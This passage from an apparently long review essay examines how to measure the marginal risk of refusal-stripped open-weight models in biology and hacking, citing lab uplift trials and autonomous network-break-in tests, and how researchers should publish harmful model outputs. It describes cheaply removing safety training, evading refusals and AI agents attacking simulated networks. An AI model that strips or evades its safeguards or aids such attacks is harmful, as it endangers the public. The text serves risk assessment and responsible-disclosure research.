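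The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence about marginal risk. The researchers used the helpful-only version as a generous estimate of what an attacker might get from the public o3 by evading its refusals. But o3 runs on OpenAI's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and close accounts, so an attacker might well prefer a slightly worse model that nobody can monitor or take away. The comparison does show that gpt-oss was not far above a level OpenAI had already judged acceptable, since the company had classed o3 as below "High" capability.

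In hacking, removing the refusals made no difference, because the original gpt-oss refused none of the hacking tests. Extra training didn't help much either. OpenAI also tried the models on five simulated computer networks, four of them easy, and every model scored zero unless it received hints. On the professional-level puzzles, the researchers estimated that solving 75% of them would take 367 attempts at each puzzle. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of some software could make that many attempts, but one trying to break into a live network would probably be noticed.

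All these scores date from August 2025, and the rival models have improved a great deal since then. For example, Kimi K2's successor, K3.1 Pro, solved 81% of its developer's attack-writing tasks in October 2026. A finding that gpt-oss added little to the open-weight models of 2025 is no reason to think a new release adds little today.

### Beginners in a laboratory

The OpenAI study measured what models could do by themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift directly. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

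The participants worked without human guidance on five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models having cut the success rate to about a quarter or having more than doubled it. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

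The trial found no significant difference, but the models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit:

- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.
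- The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers decided on this analysis after the low success rates had become clear, so it deserves less trust than a planned one.

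The upper end of that range, 2.62, probably rules out a tenfold improvement, at least for these people and these models. But a 2.62-fold improvement would still matter. If the same factor applied to the core tasks, which 6.6% of people completed without AI, about 17% would complete them with it.

The trial is also a limited guide to real attacks. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real work. The researchers switched off the companies' outer safety filters but left the models' safety training in place, though trained refusals probably mattered little because the tasks were harmless.

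Above all, the trial tested models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for the best models. In 2026, Anthropic decided to treat its strongest models as able to give significant help with biological weapons. This does not contradict the trial, because the decision concerned newer models and people with basic technical training.

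Even the internet is becoming harder to use as a baseline. To keep AI away from the internet group, the researchers had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results. Someone who wants to know what the internet adds without AI has to create an internet that most people no longer use. (Both groups, incidentally, said that the most helpful resource was YouTube.)

### Breaking into a simulated company

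The evidence on hacking has changed much faster. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The network has stronger security controls than earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find their own. They worked without human help and with their cyber safeguards off.

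GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April 2026, the institute had reported the first success by any model on a simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about 5% of the time. But even 78% would be a remarkable change from August 2025, when every model in OpenAI's study scored zero on easier networks without hints.

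Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It also cautions that nobody was defending the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

The lack of defenders may matter a good deal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model scored 100% on individual tasks in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on avoiding detection, about the same as the older model's 51%. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

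#### Who can use such a model?

The institute compared the new models with an older one, so it measured their capability. Measuring uplift, or how much the models add to what people could already do, would have required comparing people with and without AI. The distinction matters less when a model needs no human help, because a beginner who got hold of it without its safeguards might gain almost all of its ability.

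The Astra models are currently closed, so outsiders can't download them and remove their safety training. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to bypass its safeguards against hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% it didn't refuse would still help a persistent attacker, unless OpenAI noticed and closed the account.

Open-weight models are further behind. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that on a hacking index from the consultancy Booz Allen, Claude Mythos scored 80, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46, and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored 38 and 37. If GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into Zero Energy, those two probably couldn't either. But open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed ones by only several months, so the December result may show roughly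 what people will be able to download and modify during 2027.

Rankings of models can also miss the effect of the software used with them. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th out of 18 in Booz Allen's index, with a score of 13, but pairing it with a cheap additional program changed the ranking. Comparing two models without such software could therefore show a large difference that disappears when attackers add it, or miss a danger that appears only then.

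### What attackers are already doing

The evidence from real attacks changed during autumn 2026. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

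The attackers use programs that security professionals wrote for authorised testing, which let a model carry out the stages of a break-in by itself. The NCSC attributes the low cost of such attacks largely to combining these programs with cheap, capable open-weight models or with access to closed models through illegal resellers. One of the programs was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

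According to the NCSC, the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the tools don't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. The NCSC also says the tools make them more capable. Both statements can be true because the tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

An automated tool can lead to more break-ins even if each attempt is less likely to succeed. Suppose an attacker working by hand targets 10 companies a month and gets into 10% of them, or one company. With the tool, the attacker targets 500 companies a month and gets into only 2% of them, or ten companies. Someone who compared only the quality of individual attacks would conclude that the tool had made the attacker worse.

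The same automation gives defenders an advantage, since the current tools are noisy and easy to detect. The NCSC also says that organisations could prevent nearly everything it has seen by following standard security advice. Under the framework from Kapoor and colleagues, the added risk is real but, for now, fairly easy to defend against. That may not last. After the test on Zero Energy, the agency published a response titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

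The November report is good evidence that criminals use open-weight models, but it can't show how much harm comes from removing safety training. It describes "a marked rise" without giving a number, and it groups open-weight models with stolen or resold access to closed ones. Attackers may not need an unrestricted model, since the ordinary gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking tests. Much hacking looks like legitimate security work, so a model that refused all hacking requests would be useless to defenders.

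### Why hacking and biology differ

A model can do almost all of a computer break-in itself. It writes a command, gets the result within seconds and tries again if the command fails. In a biology laboratory, a person has to handle the materials, and a mistake may not show for days. Much of the skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is also hard to put into words, which may be why the participants in the laboratory trial found videos so useful.

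Researchers can also observe hacking more easily than biological attacks. Hacking is common enough for an agency to notice a rise within a couple of months. Biological attacks are so rare that we would learn very little from seeing none carried out with an unrestricted model's help. The AI Security Institute could let a model attack an entire simulated company, but nobody can ethically run the biological equivalent, so Hong and colleagues had to study harmless parts of the process.

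The contrast cannot all be put down to subject matter, however, because the laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and the network test appeared in December 2026. Results from the same month show almost the reverse. In August 2025, the strengthened gpt-oss beat the expert baseline on long written answers about biological threats, while it and every other model in the study scored zero on the simulated networks without hints. Those results alone might have suggested that biology was the more urgent problem.

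The written biology test measured knowledge, the network test measured whether a model could finish a job, and the laboratory trial measured whether people could finish one with a model's help, so there is no reason to expect their results to agree. Repeating the laboratory trial with the models of late 2026 would show how much of the difference in results comes from the subject matter and how much from when the tests were run. Until then, the 2025 trial is good evidence that knowledge on paper didn't make beginners competent laboratory workers at that time, but weak evidence about what today's models would do.

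### What a transcript adds to a measurement

On OpenAI's test of long written answers about biology, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the version without refusals scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The three rival open-weight models scored about the same as that version once Wallace and colleagues had got past their refusals, so on this test releasing gpt-oss added very little to what was already available. Printing a refusal from the released model beside an answer from the version without refusals could therefore badly mislead readers about marginal risk, because the pair would look like proof that removing the safety training had created a serious new danger.

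Pairs of answers like those in the 2023 papers show how a model responds before and after its safety training is removed. Measuring marginal risk requires comparing the model with whatever else the attacker could have used. An author could partly do this by putting the same request to an older unrestricted model, or by giving an ordinary user an hour with a search engine, and reporting how the results compare. Even so, a few answers can't show uplift, because uplift depends on what people manage to do with them.

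Transcripts are most useful for explaining a measurement that already exists. In the chat logs from the laboratory trial, for example, Hong and colleagues found that participants could get usable instructions for growing cells, but that the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use for the assembly task. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Readers could not have learned this from the success rates alone. The models' errors are also worth checking for in newer models, because a model that stopped making them might produce a very different result in the same trial.

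Logs of a successful break-in could show how much the model relied on a mistake in the setup, or when a human defender might have noticed the attack.

A transcript can also show that a measurement is out of date. In August 2025, it was reasonable to say that the leading models could not break into even an easy simulated network without hints. One complete transcript of a successful break-in, checked for cheating, would have disproved that claim and justified running the test again.

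## Whom can publication harm, and when is it justified?

A transcript that explains a measurement well can still hurt someone. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) identifies risks to the people a harmful text describes, the people who work with it, and the people who read the research. The paper, whose field is natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, mainly covers collections of text, such as hateful posts from social media. It leaves out harm that models trained on those collections might do later. Publishing the outputs of unrestricted models also creates a risk to the general public, because a criminal could use a published answer or repeat the experiment.

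### The people a text describes, and the people who read it

The slurs that the modified Llama 2 listed insult real groups, even though they were not aimed at any one person. Kirk and colleagues warn that printing a stereotype without comment can strengthen it. They also cite evidence that people who have seen a false headline become more likely to accept its claim, even if they know it is false. Researchers who don't belong to the group described are more likely to forget these harms and treat the text as mere data.

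Leaving a group out can harm it too. If all of a paper's examples of abuse concern one religion, readers see that religion insulted again and don't learn whether the model is just as abusive about others.

Readers may find the examples distressing, and so may peer reviewers, who have less choice about reading on. Kirk and colleagues made up a typical complaint, in which a reviewer finds the quotations upsetting despite a warning and tells the authors to stick to their methods. They think authors should be ready to justify each example, because readers sometimes need one to understand how serious a problem is.

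Authors can also become targets. After one paper on gender bias, the lead author received a wave of misogynistic abuse on Twitter. After another paper, about online misogyny, people published the authors' private details, complained to their funders and filed freedom of information requests purely to waste their time. Politicians joined in. Masking a few words in the examples would probably not have prevented any of this, because the attackers objected to the research itself. Kirk and colleagues advise authors to warn their employer before publication and to take personal contact details off the internet.

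### The people who test the models

Someone usually has to read many answers before researchers can choose which to print. This reading is often part of red-teaming, in which testers pose as malicious users and try to get harmful text out of a model. There is little good research on how this work affects testers. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated, labelled or tested content in 2023, but only nine of them did any red-teaming.

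*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming can be harder on people than content moderation, because testers help to make the harmful content, while moderators only look at what others have made. A tester may have to think and write like a white supremacist, for example. The paper cites reports of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts among testers. It also describes an experiment in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a simulated woman. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, which were weaker when she communicated only by text.

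Not every tester suffers. Pendse and colleagues note that the testers in an earlier Anthropic study felt positive about the work. It is hard to know which experience is more common, partly because many testers sign confidentiality agreements and may be afraid to talk about their jobs.

The most useful measurements come from Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans look down on, and asked them to spend 45 minutes getting chatbots to produce insulting stereotypes about people like themselves. Distress rose sharply, by an average of 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, roughly six in seven participants ended up more distressed than they began. Participants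 also came away thinking that others held their group in lower regard. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

Their self-esteem as individuals didn't change significantly, though, and 14 of them wanted more time. Many felt they were protecting other people like themselves. Nobody reported lasting distress.

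The study had no comparison group doing an equally frustrating but harmless task, and the people who found the work most frustrating also had the largest rise in negative feelings. On the other hand, Kim and colleagues had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of past trauma, and they provided a meditation break and trained observers, while ordinary workers may get much less support. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to this work in China, and they describe it as marginalised labour, often with little support from employers. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports that people who do such tasks piecemeal online often get little or no warning of what they will see. In *Trauma behind the algorithm*, Ryan (2026) reports deeply traumatic effects on people who sort violent material for AI companies, but that material includes images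 and sound as well as text.

None of these studies looked specifically at unrestricted models. Testing one may be easier because the tester can ask directly instead of spending hours playing a villain. But these models answer almost every request, so there is more to read. Automatic grading only partly reduces the reading. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), researchers had a model grade 20,812 answers, but they still read some themselves, including accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

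Most of this harm happens before publication, so withholding the paper doesn't undo it. The harm is a reason to generate less text. Kirk and colleagues suggest, for instance, using harmless dummy text while writing and testing the software, and using the real material only when the experiment needs it.

### Outputs, methods and models

Researchers can release selected outputs, the method and data they used, or the modified model itself, and each poses a very different risk to the public. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a publication most helps people who have the skill to use it but not to discover it themselves. A scientific insight may help experts most, while code helps less skilled people and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one.

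| What researchers release | Whom it could help most | What those people would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Selected outputs | Anyone who wants that particular text | Nothing more for propaganda, but usually a lot more for a weapon |
| Method and training data | People with some technical skill | A model to modify and a computer to do it on |
| Modified model | People with very little skill | A computer that can run it |

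A printed answer helps with one request, whereas a modified model will answer as many requests as its owner makes. Removing Llama 2's refusals cost so little that releasing the modified model would have saved other people very little money, but they would no longer have needed to know how to remove the refusals themselves.

Data can fall anywhere between the first two rows. A list of harmful requests without answers is usually fairly safe. The same list with a full answer to each request is a much larger set of outputs, which someone might also use to modify another model.

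#### What a mild transcript gives away

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in 2011 for a risk that comes from spreading true information. He listed many kinds. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific details, such as a blueprint. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough. In an attention hazard, the information is already available, but pointing it out makes it more likely that someone will act on it, because it narrows the huge number of methods an attacker would otherwise have to consider.

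The Llama 2 paper includes a mild output, a list of five tactics for manipulating a partner. These were probably not new to anyone, so the data hazard was close to zero. But the paper also reported that someone could strip the refusals from a leading open-weight model for less than the price of a cheap phone. That finding is an idea hazard for people who hadn't thought of removing refusals, and an attention hazard for people who had.

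Masking the five tactics would not have reduced either risk. Redaction removes dangerous details from an answer, but it can't hide that the model answered, which is usually what the paper is meant to show. Authors who redact carefully may therefore overestimate how much of the danger they have removed.

### The case for publishing

In the earlier Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues released 38,961 attempts by paid testers to get harmful replies from the company's models. They argued that transparency would help the field agree on norms, practices and technical standards for such testing, and judged that the benefits outweighed the risk of misuse.

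One benefit of publishing outputs is that other people can check the claims. Souly and colleagues could question the supposed bomb-making instructions only because the earlier paper had printed the request and the start of the answer. If it had reported only a success rate, the mistake would have been much harder to find.

Publication also puts pressure on developers, who don't always welcome bad news from their own staff but can't order an outside study to stop. One tester told Ren and colleagues about a project to generate false reports of weather disasters. Managers first wondered whether the reports could help promote the product. Later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, because they wanted the defending team to win.

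Developers can learn from each other's failures, too. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) encourages companies to share what they find for this reason. The coalition, an industry group, worries that people will punish the companies that report the most failures, and so discourage thorough testing. (Its own subject has a firm limit. Companies can't lawfully generate or keep some sexual material about children even for a test, so the question of publishing it doesn't arise.)

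#### How the Llama 2 researchers answered their critics

When the Llama 2 researchers posted a summary of their work online in 2023, some readers thought they should not have made it public. One had found the same weakness and chosen not to publish, because they thought it was wrong to publicise a danger without offering a solution. Another said their team planned to share its results privately with politicians.

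One of the researchers replied that they had asked many people whether publishing would add danger. They thought it necessary to state clearly, and show, that current safety training could not withstand this kind of modification. They didn't know whether anyone could build training that would, but thought people had to recognise the problem first. When a reader doubted that an unrestricted model offered criminals much more than an ordinary chatbot, the researcher answered that companies would probably learn to protect their chatbots, but anyone would still be able to modify an open model.

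This is a good argument for publishing the refusal counts and the cost. A private warning to politicians would have been safer, but nobody else could have checked it, and Meta could have dismissed it more easily. The argument is weaker for printing the harmful answers, since the counts and the cost already provided most of the evidence. Readers also can't learn much from "we asked around" without knowing who was asked or what those people said.

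### Does disclosure help defenders more than attackers?

Computer security researchers normally publish the flaws they find, for good reasons. The software's maker can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Several AI researchers made the same argument in 2019, during a dispute over OpenAI's decision to delay the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator. Shevlane and Dafoe examined whether the argument applies to AI research.

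They concluded that the argument often fails for AI. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary human habits, which people can't change quickly. In one case, criminals imitated the voice of a company's chief executive on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and telling them to stop would be a heavy burden to impose to prevent a few frauds.

Detecting AI-generated material doesn't always solve the problem. Researchers at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to write fake news, partly so that others could learn to spot it. But someone could make Grover's articles harder to detect by first running them through a detector and keeping only those that got past it.

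Applying Shevlane and Dafoe's framework means asking what each side would know without the publication, and what each could do with it. Knowing how to enrich uranium, for example, helps a country build a bomb but not a better shelter. They consider only the effects on security, but accept that openness has other benefits, such as letting outsiders hold laboratories to account.

Attackers benefit immediately from learning that they can remove a model's refusals, because they can use this knowledge on models they have already downloaded. Defenders benefit more slowly. Developers can filter dangerous material from the next model's training data or decide not to publish its weights, and lawmakers can require better tests, but these measures don't change the models already in circulation. Judged on this alone, disclosure seems to do more harm than good.

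Publishing early was easier to justify than waiting would have been. The unrestricted models of 2023 could do fairly little damage, so publicizing them risked little immediate harm, and the warning applied to every later open-weight model. If researchers had waited until a model was truly dangerous, the same paper would have given attackers far more help and left developers no time to prepare.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this argument out of the decision and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. That seems right when each of 20 groups could otherwise use the other 19 as an excuse to publish. Such a rule matters less when the knowledge is already so widespread that no rule could contain it.

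### Warning the developer first

In coordinated disclosure of a software flaw, the researcher reports it privately to the developer, the developer prepares a fix, and the details become public after an agreed delay. Qi and colleagues could do something similar because OpenAI still controlled GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Meta had no such control over Llama 2. It could have released a more resistant version, but anyone who wanted an unrestricted model would have kept the old one. There is also no obvious length for a delay before publication. The usual delay gives the company time to finish a fix, but in 2023 nobody knew whether a fix was possible, so waiting for one might have meant never publishing.

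Privately warning the developers of an open-weight model can still help, because they can use its answers to improve the next version even though they can't repair the copies people already have. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* tested five such models. Its plan is to notify the developers before releasing any of the raw answers, which will go only to researchers and safety teams who ask. The paper includes part of one answer about a poison, cut off before the steps that someone could follow.

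Sometimes the right party to warn is the maker of the affected product rather than the developer of the AI model. If an unrestricted model writes a working attack on a web browser, the browser's maker can fix the flaw and send users an update, so ordinary coordinated disclosure works quite well even though nobody can recall the model. There is no equivalent for a poison recipe, because nobody can send out a fix that makes people immune to the poison.

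### A precedent from drug discovery

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a similar choice. Scientists at a small company had an AI system that proposed new medicines and normally avoided toxic molecules. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, they set it to search for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including a known nerve agent and many new molecules predicted to be even more poisonous.

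The scientists published the general idea, the time it took, the number of molecules and the name of the known nerve agent, but not the list of new molecules. In Bostrom's terms, they accepted an idea hazard but avoided a data hazard. They acknowledged that deleting the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to generate them again. Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules, so the predictions could be wrong, and making one would be a separate and difficult task.

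The Llama 2 researchers struck roughly the same balance when they withheld their model and method, but they also printed some of what the model wrote. Urbina and colleagues persuaded many people without showing any new molecules. Leaving out examples was easier for them in one respect, because readers can recognize a threatening letter but few could have judged a chemical formula by looking at it.

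Both groups also told people something many had not considered. Urbina and colleagues admitted that they had never thought about misuse before they were invited to the conference. Now that thousands of unrestricted models are freely available, another demonstration that refusals can be removed would teach attackers little, but it would also warn hardly anyone. To justify printing harmful text today, authors need a finding that refusal counts can't convey, such as evidence that graders have been mistaking nonsense for expertise. A few harmless-looking but wrong answers would be enough to show that without helping anyone cause harm.

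## How should a harmful output be shown, and what do researchers do in practice?

Researchers who think a paper needs a harmful example must also decide how much of it to print and how to present it. Kirk and colleagues would prefer that papers print no harmful text, but accept that some arguments need it. For those cases they recommend four steps adapted from journalism: preview, distance, disclaim and respect.

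### Preview, distance, disclaim, respect

Previewing harmful text means warning readers before they reach it. Authors put a clearly visible warning in the abstract or introduction, at least a page before the first example, and keep examples off the first page so that nobody reads one by accident.

Authors can distance themselves from a harmful output by making it obvious, even to someone skimming, that they neither wrote it nor agree with it. They can quote as little as possible, format every quotation the same way, and print quotations in grey or put a watermark over them. Pale grey is hard for people with poor sight to read, so a labelled box is probably better. Authors can also replace the target of an insult with IDENTITY and the insult with SLUR, which shows how the sentence works without insulting a particular group.

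Disclaiming means correcting a false claim on the spot, with a reference, and saying where the text came from. For example, a paper that quotes a story linking the MMR vaccine to autism should state right beside the quote that there is no such link.

To respect the people or group a harmful output describes, researchers remove names and other identifying details, avoid repeating insulting terms in their own sentences, and try to imagine how the page would look to someone from that group.

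Kirk and colleagues turned this advice into a checklist called HarmCheck. Authors write a short statement on each of the four steps, and a fifth on the risks to everybody involved and how the team protected its own members. The statement on disclaiming is optional because it matters mainly for false information. Kirk and colleagues want HarmCheck to start a discussion, and warn against treating it as a formality.

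The four steps work best for text that is harmful in itself. Printing weapon instructions in grey doesn't make them less useful to an attacker, so text like that also needs cuts.

### The smoking article, presented this way

Lermen and colleagues warned readers about the false smoking article from their modified Llama 2 and distanced themselves from it. To follow the rest of the advice, they could have made the warning more specific, for example "page 6 describes a false news article about the health effects of smoking".

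On page 6, the authors would put a short paraphrase in a box labelled "model output, false". They might write that the model produced a news report denying the risks of smoking, credited the main finding to a "Dr. John Smith", and twice admitted that smoking is dangerous. In the same box, they would state that smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease, and that the study appears not to exist. They could also explain why a fake study matters. As *STREAM (ChemBio)* recounts, tobacco companies spent decades using flawed research to promote smoking as safe.

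The paraphrase keeps the model's two admissions, which a short excerpt might have left out. It also avoids printing a false headline that some readers would later half believe. But nobody can judge from a paraphrase how convincing the article was. If the example is meant to show this, the authors need to print at least a paragraph of the original, with the correction in the same box so that a screenshot captures both.

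The respect step matters little for this article, which insults no group, but it matters much more for the paper's list of slurs, because readers can often guess a slur from the few letters the asterisks leave visible. It would have been enough to write, "The model listed several slurs against these groups."

### Do content warnings work?

Kirk and colleagues cited research suggesting that warnings could do some harm, but thought that warnings probably did more good than harm by telling readers what to expect. Later evidence gives less reason to be confident of this.

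In *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2024), Bridgland, Jones and Bellet combined the results of 12 studies. *Caution*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, gives the number of studies behind each result. People who read a warning were more anxious before seeing the material (five studies) and no less distressed afterwards (nine studies). They looked at the material about as often as people who had no warning (five studies) and understood written material equally well (three studies). According to the meta-analysis's abstract, however, the findings on avoidance were mixed, and in some circumstances warnings made people more likely to look.

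Newer work outside the laboratory supports this. In Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week about the warnings they saw. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning looked at the material anyway, out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of trauma, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it. By contrast, 48% of students in *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 71% thought it would lead others to.

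The wording of a warning may matter. Setionago (2026), in *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response*, describes an experiment in which 143 adults watched a 12-minute film of violence and a fatal car crash. One group read a detailed warning about the content and the reactions it might cause, another read only that the film might be distressing, and a third saw only an age restriction. All three groups were about equally anxious, but over the next three days, those who had read the vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than those who had read the detailed one.

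In *How to Design a Trigger Warning* (2026), Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues conclude from their experiment that warnings are most beneficial when they name both the content and the likely reactions. "Least harmful" might be more accurate, because the group with only an age restriction did not have the extra memories either. The experiment is therefore better evidence against vague warnings than for detailed ones.

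Warnings may still be worth giving as a courtesy, though there is little evidence for that either. Participants in the film experiment said they felt respected whether or not they received a warning. Flinders University's *Trigger warnings fall flat, but safe spaces build trust in the classroom* (2025) reports on 738 US students who watched a short lecture about trauma, and suggests that a warning from the instructor may not make students feel more supported.

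Most of this research concerns films, lectures and social media, and people reading a technical paper for work may behave differently. A warning also takes only one line and lets the few readers who want to skip a page do so. So the evidence supports the advice from Kirk and colleagues to say what kind of harm is coming, but it doesn't support the idea that warnings protect readers. Printing less of the harmful text, or moving long examples to an appendix that readers have to look for, probably protects them better.

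### How much of the text to show

Authors have roughly five options, from the most open to the least:

| What the authors publish | What a reader can check | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | Whether it is coherent and complete and, with the right expertise, correct | That it is typical |
| The text with some words masked | Its tone, structure and length | That the masked details are right |
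| An abridged excerpt | That the model began to comply, and how specific it was | That the rest was as good as the start |
| A description and a score | How the answer compares with others graded the same way | The description and the grader |
| Nothing, but access on request | Nothing without access, everything with it | That somebody independent has looked |

Readers can still tell that an abusive message is vicious when its target is masked. In harmful instructions, however, the masked ingredient or quantity may be exactly what an expert needs to judge whether the instructions would work.

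*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an invented example of careful masking: a question and answer about making a pathogen more dangerous. It removes the pathogen and the modification, and marks each cut with a note describing what was there, such as four steps of a procedure totalling about 600 words. It also gives the question's difficulty, which is close to average for the test. Readers learn the kind and length of the missing material, but they can't tell from the notes whether it was nonsense.

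#### Cutting before the dangerous part

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026) cuts short an answer about a poison, printing only enough to show that it contained technical detail.

This was the right choice for safety, but as with the 2023 excerpt about explosives, readers can't tell from the page alone whether the missing part contained anything useful.

Authors can reduce this problem by saying how much they cut and asking a qualified outsider to confirm what the missing part contains. For details too sensitive to print, *STREAM (ChemBio)* similarly recommends showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that body's statement in the developer's report.

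#### Giving only a score

A score means little unless the reader knows what counted as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked for fake news and wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla. A search for refusal phrases counts that headline as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. A reader would notice the mistake from the headline but not from the success rate alone.

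The researchers ran eight graders on the same 1,040 answers, mostly refusals, from two small Llama models. Across the graders and the two models, success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. With one grader, which scored answers from 1 to 5, the overall rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

OpenAI's moderation filter made the newer Llama look clearly less safe than the older one, while a human annotator found little difference. The filter flagged 34 of the newer model's answers that the annotator did not consider harmful, and 32 of these appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Printing a few of these refusals would have exposed the mistake without putting anyone at risk.

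The eight graders agreed with one another on 928 of the answers and split on the other 112. Those 112 included 39 of the 48 answers that the annotator considered successful attacks. So authors who can print only a few examples should take some from the disputed cases, which show where a grader drew the line. (The annotator was one of the researchers, working alone, so another person might have drawn it elsewhere.)

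#### Access on request

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* makes its raw answers available only on request, but its ethics statement does not explain how the researchers will check who is asking. A stricter policy would name the person or committee who decides and the conditions for access. Depositing the records with an institution would also help keep them available, since authors change jobs and stop answering old email addresses.

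*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), suggests three levels of disclosure. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can get more sensitive material, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix the problem.

Wan and colleagues made a more open choice in the same month and plan to release their models' answers for research use, with a content warning. The two decisions are compatible, because Wan and colleagues used a public set of requests and two small models from 2023 and 2024, whereas the other team also tested a much larger recent model. The case for restricting access to a model's answers is stronger when the model is more capable.

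### Requests whose answers are easy to find

Researchers can avoid most of these compromises by choosing requests that anyone could answer with a search engine, as Souly and colleagues did for StrongREJECT. They can then print a whole answer at little risk, and readers can check it against an ordinary reference book, which they can't do with a masked answer.

This works well for showing that a model complies, or that a grader gives high marks to nonsense, but it can't show that a model has hard-to-find knowledge. As a compromise for sensitive tests, ISED Canada suggests describing how the dataset was built and perhaps including made-up examples. Authors could likewise print an easy answer in full to show how the grading works and give only scores for the hard ones. They need to say that the printed example is easier than the rest, or readers will take it as typical.

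Authors should also test any claim that an answer is "easy to find". They could ask someone without specialist knowledge to look for it, and report how long the search took. Printing the links that person found would defeat the purpose of withholding the answer.

### Text that is illegal to make or keep

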